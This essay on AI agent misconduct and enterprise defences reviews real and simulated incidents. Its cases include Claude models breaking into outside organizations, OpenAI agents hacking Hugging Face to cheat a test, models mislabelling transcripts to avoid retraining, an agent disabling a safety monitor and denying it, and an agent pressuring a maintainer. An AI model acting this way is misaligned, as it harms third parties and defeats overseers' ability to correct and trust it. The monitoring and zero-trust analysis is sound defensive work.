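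DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs of this scenario, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. This is a different kind of failure from the sabotage, because the agent was obeying its user. An agent that obeys whoever is using it can harm everyone else with a stake in the company, as in the Five Eyes example of an insider who gets an update agent to clear the firewall logs.

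### A wrong answer of one word

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade the work of other models. Lynch and colleagues asked several models to judge whether the AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

The researchers then varied one sentence about what would happen to the labels. When the sentence implied that a correct label would train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the sentence implied the reverse, the model gave the wrong label in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference.

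A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, partly because the model often declined to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, several Claude models still gave wrong labels, at rates up to 26.7%. Models from other developers gave wrong labels much less often, but the researchers had picked transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects that tend to provoke strong moral reactions in Claude models.

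This experiment is the best evidence that harmful work can look like ordinary work. The sabotaged training run left a planted file that someone could find, but a wrong label is a single word in the expected format, and only a person who reread the transcript would notice it. An agent that scores suppliers or sorts complaints could slant its results in the same way, and each result would look like a matter of judgement.

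### Intrusions during Anthropic's security tests

All the behavior described so far occurred in simulations, and models may behave differently when they recognize that they are in one. In 2026, developers accidentally learned what some models do when they reach real systems.

On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. In August the company found a fourth intrusion, from January, in test records that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined what had gone wrong. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers and was told it had no internet access. In fact it did, because the outside partner that built the tests had misconfigured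 them. Everyone involved had trusted the isolation, and there was no other safeguard to keep the models away from real targets.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI took it down within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately test new packages, but one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third parties' systems.

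Anthropic notified the victims, strengthened the isolation of its test systems and set new requirements for partners. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, but by September it considered that explanation too generous.

The evidence for the change is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same material from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The analysts then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model noted that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but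 it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs with or without the added signs. It refrained from uploading the package to the real site only when told unambiguously that it was on the live internet.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns from the same stage, so its stopping may have been luck.

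Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read before acting, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A company that states its rules at the start of a job that long should not count on the model to follow them near the end.

Newer models did better in a simulated replay of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Of the models Anthropic tested, Mythos 5 was also the most willing to leave its sandbox, the isolated computer that runs an agent's code, when it could not complete a task inside. It is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, because cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation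 awareness* that 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts showed signs that suspecting a test had shaped a choice, as did 43% of those for its successor, Mythos 5.2.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but let them use this service, which could reach the internet to download packages. The agents got it to send other requests on their behalf.

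The package service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. OpenAI had assumed that an approved service would do only what it was meant to do, as Microsoft had assumed about its Teams and Bing addresses. The agents also left one another messages in the package service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.

They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

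The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, each requiring them to break into a piece of software, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion. Many agents kept going after they had the answer they needed because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the later break-ins gained them nothing.

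Some agents' reasoning shows that they recognized a limit and crossed it anyway. One held back because its task did not cover attacks on real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization. Others of the same company's agents refused to take part in the same situation, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

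OpenAI's staff noticed messages and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant. An automated alert on 19 July led investigators to discover the full extent of what had happened. OpenAI rebuilt the package service, tightened isolation and paused some of its training. It is also teaching its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

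Neither company's agents did anything that looked like office work, yet the Claude intrusion from January went unnoticed for about seven months. Harmful actions can go undetected even when they don't blend in, if nobody is examining the work.

### Workarounds on real websites

The intrusions happened in tests where the models had instructions to attack something. A procurement agent has no such instructions, and Anthropic thinks this kind of conduct is unlikely in ordinary use.

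However, milder versions have occurred in less hostile settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and reaching data that required a fee or an access token. The models also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal and the conduct much less serious than the intrusions.

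Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This is the same behavior that OpenAI found in its agents, with smaller consequences.

The best-known case in Anthropic's disclosure does not fit the pattern. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's rules prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police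 website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior.

Outside of tests, an agent has also tried to pressure a person. Lynch and colleagues describe MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The case loosely resembles the blackmail scenario, although the agent acted in public and had no secret to exploit.

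Individual cases don't show how often agents misbehave. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives some of the few available rates. It reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, a company whose agents produce a million responses a month could see up to 100 attempted workarounds and two clear cases of dishonesty each month. The true numbers could be higher, because the monitoring counts only what it detects.

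### Mistake, overreach or deception

These cases differ most in what the agent would have done with better information, and in what it told its operator.

A mistaken agent has the facts or the instructions wrong and would act differently if someone corrected it. The attack by Opus 4.7 was partly a mistake. The model thought a real company was part of the exercise because the names matched, and in reruns it attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. But this was more than a simple error, because the model had recognized that the company was real and almost never questioned whether the attack was allowed.

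The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. The statement was false and the model had no basis for it, so a human who sent it would be lying to the police. But the model was generating examples of things people do on web pages, and nothing public suggests it was trying to mislead anyone. A gap in the instructions and a poor grasp of the consequences are enough to explain the tip.

Overreach is pursuing the assigned task in ways the operator would not accept. It covers most of what Mythos 5 did, the Hugging Face intrusion, and the workarounds on websites. MJ Rathbun's attack probably counts too, since it served the agent's original purpose of getting its code accepted. Overreach has therefore occurred in real use as well as in tests, and it is the best-documented kind of misconduct by agents.

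Deception matters most to a company when an agent deliberately gives its operator a false account so that the operator will not intervene. Gemini 3.1 Pro's status report is a clear example, but it comes from a simulation. No documented case from ordinary deployment is comparable.

That absence needs two qualifications. First, the agents in the real incidents did deceive outsiders, because a malicious package works only if someone installs it thinking it is something else. Second, OpenAI found an agent in training that was supposed to recreate a program but copied the original into its submission. The submission would have given whoever graded it a false impression of how the agent had done the work, even if the agent was thinking only of the score.

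### Engineering failures or early signs

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the Claude intrusions to a misconfigured test and argues that no model decided to break out. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the intrusions. OpenAI's results also support this reading. In a later test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Those protections had been deliberately removed for the tests, and some of the tasks may have had no solution.

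The configuration explains how the harm reached real victims, but not why models in the same position acted differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to join in, and Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than its successors in an identical replay. If the configuration were the whole cause, changing the model would not have mattered so much.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, poses another problem for the engineering view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Institute staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so misconfiguration was not to blame. The model still went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's actions affected real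 people and organizations.

Others see the incidents as early signs of something worse. OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning shot", and *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think more concerning behavior may follow. Part of the worry is that an agent with a habit of working around obstacles does more damage if it can find new security flaws by itself.

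An Anthropic study from November 2025 suggests that overreach can also turn into deception. Researchers gave an experimental model material on how to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on some of the tasks used to develop Claude. As it learned to cheat, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Nobody had trained it to do those things, although the researchers had prepared it to cheat. The released models involved in the 2026 incidents had plenty of chances to hide what they had done, but Anthropic found no sign that they tried.

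Anthropic's own estimate of the risk has risen slightly. In a pilot report on its models from the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) argued that they posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still considers severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior very unlikely, but lists the possibility that models are better at covert action than the company believes. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing the recent incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), who sharply criticizes Anthropic on other points in the independent commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for the newest model.

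Those ratings concern catastrophes, but a company deciding how far to trust a procurement agent has a more modest problem. On present evidence, the agent is unlikely to be plotting against its employer. It is more likely to meet a blocked payment late in a long job, find a colleague's access token in a shared folder, and use it. Even if the payment were correct, the accounting system would accept the token and record that the colleague had paid the bill.

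## Can insider-threat monitoring notice a harmful agent?

Employees misused their access long before companies had agents. They borrow passwords, approve invoices from friends and copy customer lists before they resign. Insider-threat monitoring means watching people with legitimate access for signs of such misuse. An agent has legitimate access too, so a company might hope to monitor it in the same way.

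### How companies watch people

Much of the standard advice on insider threats comes from CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insider cases for more than two decades. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives similar guidance. Both define an insider as anyone who has or once had authorized access, including contractors and former staff. The threat can be accidental, as when an employee emails the payroll file to the wrong address.

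A firewall does little against someone who already has permission to be inside, so insider-threat programmes look for changes in behavior. Software learns each person's usual pattern of logins, downloads and payments, called a baseline, and raises an alert when their activity departs from it. If a clerk who opens about 60 supplier records a day opens 9,000 one evening, someone should ask why, though the reason may be innocent, such as preparing for an audit.

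Colleagues and managers notice things that software can't. In the sabotage cases that CERT examined with the US Secret Service, most insiders had a grievance, often after a dismissal or a dispute at work, and people around them had frequently noticed a change in them. CERT therefore advises companies to include personnel managers and lawyers in their insider-threat programmes alongside security staff, and to give employees a confidential way to raise concerns.

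Separation of duties limits the damage even when nobody notices anything wrong. One employee enters a supplier's new bank details and a different one approves them, so a theft takes two dishonest employees, or one who can fool a colleague. When an alert or a report comes in, investigators reconstruct events from the logs and interview those involved. The prospect of an investigation also deters employees, since most have a job and a reputation to lose.

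### What carries over to an agent

Logging is the part of insider-threat monitoring that transfers best to AI agents. A company can record every tool call an agent makes, with its inputs and results, and often the reasoning the model writes before acting. No employer has such a complete record of a human employee's work. Investigators can also put an agent back in the same situation and see what it does, as Anthropic's analysts did with Claude Mythos 5.

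Two-party approval also carries over to AI assistants, provided the second party is independent. If one copy of a model approves payments proposed by another copy, an email that misleads one may mislead both. The models could also share a bias, as several Claude models did when they mislabelled transcripts in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues. A human who approves 300 payments a day, nearly all of them correct, may eventually stop reading them.

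Reports from colleagues are less useful for noticing a harmful agent, because staff mostly see an agent's results and not how it works. Employees can often tell when a colleague is in trouble, but they have much less practice with agents. Staff at OpenAI saw early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion but did not recognize them. People outside the organization will still report some problems, such as suppliers whose payments don't arrive.

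Other parts of an insider-threat programme assume that the insider is a person with a life outside work. Investigators look for a motive, such as debt, resentment or a job offer from a competitor. An agent has no debts, and if an outsider's email has manipulated it, the motive is the outsider's. Investigators can't learn anything from working hours either, because an agent may run all night.

An agent's closest equivalent to personal stress may be a blocked task, which preceded many of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. A monitor could watch an agent more closely when it has just failed several times at the same step, as a manager might watch an employee after a bad review.

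Fear of punishment is the hardest element to replace. A company can retrain an agent or withdraw its credentials, but there is little reason to expect these repairs to deter the next agent. A threat may even make things worse, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Deterrence still works on the people who use agents. An employee thinking of asking the update agent to clear the firewall logs may reconsider if the request will be recorded under their name.

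### What is normal for an agent?

Baselines work best when a job changes slowly. An accounts clerk might use the same six programs every day, in much the same order. In one morning, a general-purpose agent might match invoices to orders, search 4,000 contracts for a clause a lawyer requested, and write and run a short program. Bulk reading, unfamiliar files and odd hours are warning signs in a person, but they are part of the work the company bought the agent to do.

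The volume of agents' actions makes a harmful agent harder to notice. An event that happens once in 100,000 actions would be remarkable in a clerk's career, but it happens about ten times a day among agents that carry out a million actions daily.

An agent may also serve many people through one account. A baseline for that account might combine, for example, the work of a financial analyst and a warehouse manager, so it wouldn't describe either person's normal behavior. The agent's behavior varies even on identical requests, and it can change overnight when the supplier replaces the model. The company then has to build a new baseline or put up with a burst of false alarms.

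A baseline records usual behavior, whether or not that behavior is right. If an agent has used a shared access token to get around a slow approval step since its first day, the workaround is part of its baseline, and the software would raise an alert only if the agent stopped using it.

Monitoring works better when it compares an agent's action with other runs of the same task instead of with everything the agent has done. An agent paying invoices normally reads them, matches them to orders and issues payments. It seldom needs to change a supplier's bank details, so such a change would stand out, even if the agent makes dozens of them a day when it works for the team that maintains supplier records.

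Harmful behavior is even easier to notice in agents with one narrow job. For example, a bulk export of Salesforce data was obviously unusual for Drift, a sales chat product.

### Two log entries for one act

Comparing an action with its task is possible only if the log records the task. Suppose that at 14:02 someone or something changes a supplier's bank details, and the next payment goes to a thief. The accounting system might have recorded this:

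> 14:02. Maria Okafor. Changed bank details, supplier 4471.

Or it might have recorded the same act like this:

> 14:02. Procurement agent, acting for Maria Okafor. Task: pay this week's invoices. Changed bank details, supplier 4471.

With the short entry, investigators will start by looking at Okafor. They will ask her manager whether she has a grievance and compare the change with her usual work. If she was at lunch while the agent went through her inbox, these steps will lead them away from the cause, and she may have no way to prove that the agent did it. The short entry can also protect a guilty employee, because anyone who shares a login with an agent can blame the agent.

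From the longer entry, investigators know to check the agent's own record for what it read before 14:02. The entry does not name an outsider whose email may have prompted the change, but investigators can look for that email in the record. The entry also shows a mismatch between the task and the action, which a monitor could flag before the next payment goes out.

A log that identifies only the agent, as in the Five Eyes procurement example, can't show whose request the agent was acting on, if anyone's.

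The accounting system has to take these details from a source it can verify, because an agent could misreport its own identity and task. If the agent signs in with Okafor's password, the system can identify only Okafor. To write the longer entry, the system needs a credential that identifies both Okafor and the agent.

### Nine real alarms in a thousand

Even with good logs, a monitor has to find a few harmful actions among a very large number of harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

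The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. The company therefore gets about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 (0.9%) are real.

In general,

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (the fraction of all actions that are harmful), d is the fraction of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the fraction of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. Here b is 0.00001, so the false alarms in the second term of the denominator swamp the real ones. A monitor that caught every harmful action would hardly help, with 10 real alarms among 1,010. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving 9 real alarms among 109, or about 8%.

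At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms would take 168 hours to review, a full day's work for 21 people. More than 99% of the alarms would be false, and reviewers who learn to expect that will be tempted to dismiss a real one.

The company can reduce the load in several ways. The figures below rest on invented but plausible assumptions.

| Method | Alarms to review per day | Real ones among them | Share that are real |
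|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Rank alarms by severity and review the top 50, which contain 6 real ones | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Monitor only the 20,000 riskiest actions, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones | about 27 | about 7 | 26% |
| Add a second check that passes on 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones | about 18 | about 8 | 45% |

Ranking leaves three detected cases unread, a narrower scope excludes two harmful actions, and the second check discards about one real alarm a day. If the company combined the narrower scope with the second check, nearly every remaining alarm would be real, but the monitor would miss between three and four of the ten harmful actions.

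The estimate for the second check also assumes that its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. Another copy of the same model would probably repeat some of the monitor's mistakes, but a phone call to the supplier, using a number already on file, would not.

#### How rare is misconduct?

The base rate of ten in a million is also an assumption, and it may be far too low for lesser kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and others from Transluce, the research organization where the work was done. A language model judged each session against written rules and counted misconduct as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

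In 1.9% of the public sessions, the agent severely weakened a monitoring or review process without the user's permission, for example by merging code it was not authorized to merge. In 1.8%, it severely overstated its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

If 2% of sessions were bad, the monitor in the example would raise about 19 alarms in 1,000 sessions, and 18 would be real. But a session contains many actions, and most of what Zhang counted is far less serious than stealing a payment. A company can therefore expect useful alarms about careless work but nearly useless ones about theft, even from a monitor that is equally accurate at both.

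The judge found almost no severe cases of weakened review in nearly 3,700 of Transluce's sessions, so its false-alarm rate on that kind of work is probably around 0.1% or lower. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview flagged attempted workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of responses, so its false-alarm rate may be lower still. But a low alarm rate is useful only if the monitor also catches most of the misconduct.

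### What developers report about their own agents

AI developers have good reason to detect harmful agents, because their own agents now help write code, train models and do safety research. Their approach resembles an insider-threat programme with an AI model as the first analyst. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, describes it in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Separate AI models review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether a flagged case is concerning and decide what to do about it. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published information about such monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic.

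The review happens after the agent has acted. That may be soon enough for a sabotaged experiment, which the team can run again, but it is too late to stop a payment. Monitors can also block an action before it takes effect, but false alarms then interrupt legitimate work. The monitor in the example would stop about 1,000 harmless actions a day.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned to real-time monitoring after agents in one of its own security tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute also tightened controls on internet access and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

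#### How much the monitors cover

The most detailed outside look at a developer's monitoring took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the system from inside the company. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's research and security staff.

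METR estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) defines these as models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR also found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

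A monitor can catch harmful actions only in the traffic it reviews. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions it reviews and reviews 75% to 94% of the traffic, it catches between 68% and 85% of harmful actions overall. This assumes that harm is as common in the unmonitored traffic as in the monitored traffic, which nobody can confirm without examining the unmonitored traffic. The share of traffic eligible for monitoring is also only an upper limit on what the monitor actually reviews.

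The estimates describe the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already making changes. OpenAI also has unusual expertise and full control of its own models, so a typical business that buys an agent from a supplier is unlikely to match the 99.2% figure, especially if different departments have set up their own agents.

#### What the monitoring has found

OpenAI publishes reports of misconduct by its internal agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* describes two coding tasks from a report that OpenAI updated on 20 October 2026. In both tasks, agents disrupted the monitoring of their own behavior, and no automatic safeguard stopped either disruption. At least one looks partly like a misunderstanding, because the agent applied an instruction about Slack messages too broadly. OpenAI has since revised one of its review checks.

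Constantin reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This is probably the other of these two cases. If the denial was deliberate, it is the closest known example from real work to the false status report in the simulated sabotage. It could also have been an error, since models sometimes describe their own actions wrongly. Either way, investigators should not use an agent's interview answers in place of the log.

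A cybersecurity researcher quoted by EconoTimes warned that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can disable it. Insider-threat programmes likewise hold that an employee under review should not administer the system that reviews them. This rule is one of the easier ones to apply to agents, because a company can keep the monitor and its logs under an account that no agent can use.

#### How well the monitors work

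Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI argues that the published results are not enough for outsiders to judge the monitoring as a whole. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often flagged transcripts reach a human, and later filters may discard some. In the worked example, if a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and a filter keeps 90% of those, only 81% reach reviewers, who will then misjudge a few.

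OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. This is a strong objection, since the monitor is meant to find what employees miss.

GovAI wants companies to publish what fraction of agents' work they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Anthropic's late discovery of the January intrusion showed that the speed of detection can matter as much as its accuracy.

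Some of this information may soon become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish three measurements, including how well they oversee their agents' actions, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, lists what such evaluators should test, including the monitoring's coverage, its ability to detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may have the same faults as the agent it watches.

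#### Looking inside the model

The closest thing available to a test for a model's motive is monitoring its internal activity, a kind of evidence that no employer has about a human employee. This activity consists of numbers, and researchers have developed tools that translate some of it into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, where they can check for problems that the model has not put into words.

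Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Most companies that use agents also cannot use these tools, because reading a model's internal activity requires direct access to the model. A business that rents Claude or GPT over the internet sees only what the model writes and does, and has to rely on the developer to examine its internal activity.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

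AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. While testing new models before their release, AISI has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

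Developers have seen similar changes. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of a task internally leaves less for a monitor to read, so neither finding means that the models are hiding anything.

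Models also increasingly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it may not have believed this or acted on it. Still, a company that uses an agent's behavior during a one-month trial as the baseline has to assume that the agent will behave the same way afterwards. Employers make the same assumption about people on probation and are sometimes wrong.

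These trends matter most where the reasoning is the best evidence of harm. If the procurement agent marks down a competent supplier's bid for a bad reason, the only other evidence may be a score that looks reasonable, so a monitor that can't read the reasoning has little to examine. The trends matter less if the agent sends a payment to a new account, because the payment appears in the bank's records no matter how little the model wrote beforehand, and a second person can still call the supplier to check.

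## What does zero-trust architecture fix, and what does it leave?

A monitor often examines a payment after the money has gone. Access control applies earlier, when the accounting system accepts or refuses the request. Zero-trust architecture organizes access control so that no request succeeds merely because of where it comes from or because someone approved a similar one last month.

### From one checkpoint to many

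Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall to keep strangers out. Anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of systems, and an intruder who got past the firewall could move from a receptionist's computer to the payroll server with little in the way. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) call this lateral movement and count it among the biggest problems of the older design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the document as SP 800-207, and the Five Eyes guidance on agents still directs companies to it.

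The network's edge has also become harder to find, because employees work from home on their own laptops and company data is stored on cloud providers' servers. A group called the Jericho Forum was publicizing the problem in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

Allow lists work on the same principle as the firewall, since a sender or website needs approval only once.

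Rose and colleagues compare the older security model to an airport where passengers pass through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects, like a check at the door of every aircraft. Some trust remains behind each door, so the name is a slight exaggeration. Zero trust aims to make the trusted area as small as possible and assumes that an attacker is already inside the network.

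### A payment request, step by step

Suppose the procurement agent wants to pay $18,400 to supplier 4471. In the design that Rose and colleagues describe, a policy engine decides whether to allow the payment, a policy administrator carries out that decision, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it.

1. The agent's tool call reaches a gateway in front of the accounting system. This gateway is the enforcement point, and the network offers no other route to the accounting system.
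2. The gateway sends the details to the policy engine over a separate channel that the agent can't use.
3. The engine collects evidence about the agent, the server it runs on, the accounting system and the circumstances.
4. The engine applies the company's policy, which might let this agent pay approved suppliers up to $25,000 from a fully updated server. It then logs its decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open the connection. It closes the connection when the work is done.

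The policy engine checks which agent is making the request and how it proved its identity. It can also check the server's software version, missing security updates and signs of tampering. Each resource has its own minimum requirements, which should be stricter for sensitive systems such as accounting. The engine also considers the time, the location, reports of current attacks and the agent's recent behavior. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, has a similar list for human users.

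A company can combine this evidence in two ways. It can set criteria that a request must meet in full, or it can have the engine calculate a score,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a piece of evidence, each w is the weight the company gives it, and the engine allows the request if S exceeds a threshold. Scores adapt more quickly to changing conditions, but strong evidence of one kind can then compensate for weak evidence of another. An agent with impeccable credentials might be allowed to pay from a server that someone has tampered with. For payments, fixed criteria seem safer for at least the essential checks.

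How often the engine makes access decisions matters more for agents than for people. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", but under their more detailed principles, access is granted per session and the requester need only have been checked "sometime recently". This is reasonable for a clerk who opens the accounting program and pays six invoices. An agent might make 600 payments in one session, and a gateway that approved only the connection would check none of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend a decision for each request. The gateway must also be able to read the requests to distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry.

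These checks can block legitimate work. If the policy engine goes offline, the organization can't pay anyone. Rose and colleagues also expect badly set rules to refuse legitimate requests at first, until they are tuned.

### Stale approvals, shared keys and open paths

In the older design, the procurement agent could keep using a permission that the company granted on the day it went live. With zero trust, the engine decides on each payment separately, so a change in the agent's status takes effect at once. If the security team learns at 10:00 that one of the agent's tools has been compromised and marks the agent as unsafe, the engine refuses the payment at 10:01. But if nobody has noticed the compromised tool, the engine has the same information as on the first day and makes the same decision.

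When four agents share one key, the policy engine can't identify which one is making a request, so it can't apply a policy meant for only one of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to give each agent its own keys, keep a register of agents, and refuse any key that isn't on it.

Rose and colleagues add that a user's credentials alone don't establish which device is making the request. A thief who copies the agent's key and uses it from a home computer should fail a device check. A misaligned agent that uses a colleague's access token from a shared folder should also fail, because the request comes from the agent's server rather than the colleague's laptop. Salesforce might have stopped the Drift thief with such a check if it had known which machines Drift normally used. The check wouldn't stop a thief who controls the agent's own server.

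Zero trust was designed to remove open network paths. On an older network, a compromised scheduling tool could contact the accounting system directly because both were inside the firewall. Segmentation divides the network into small segments, each behind its own gateway. On an undivided network of 40 systems, a compromised system can try to reach the other 39. With ten segments of four, it can try to reach only three without passing through a gateway.

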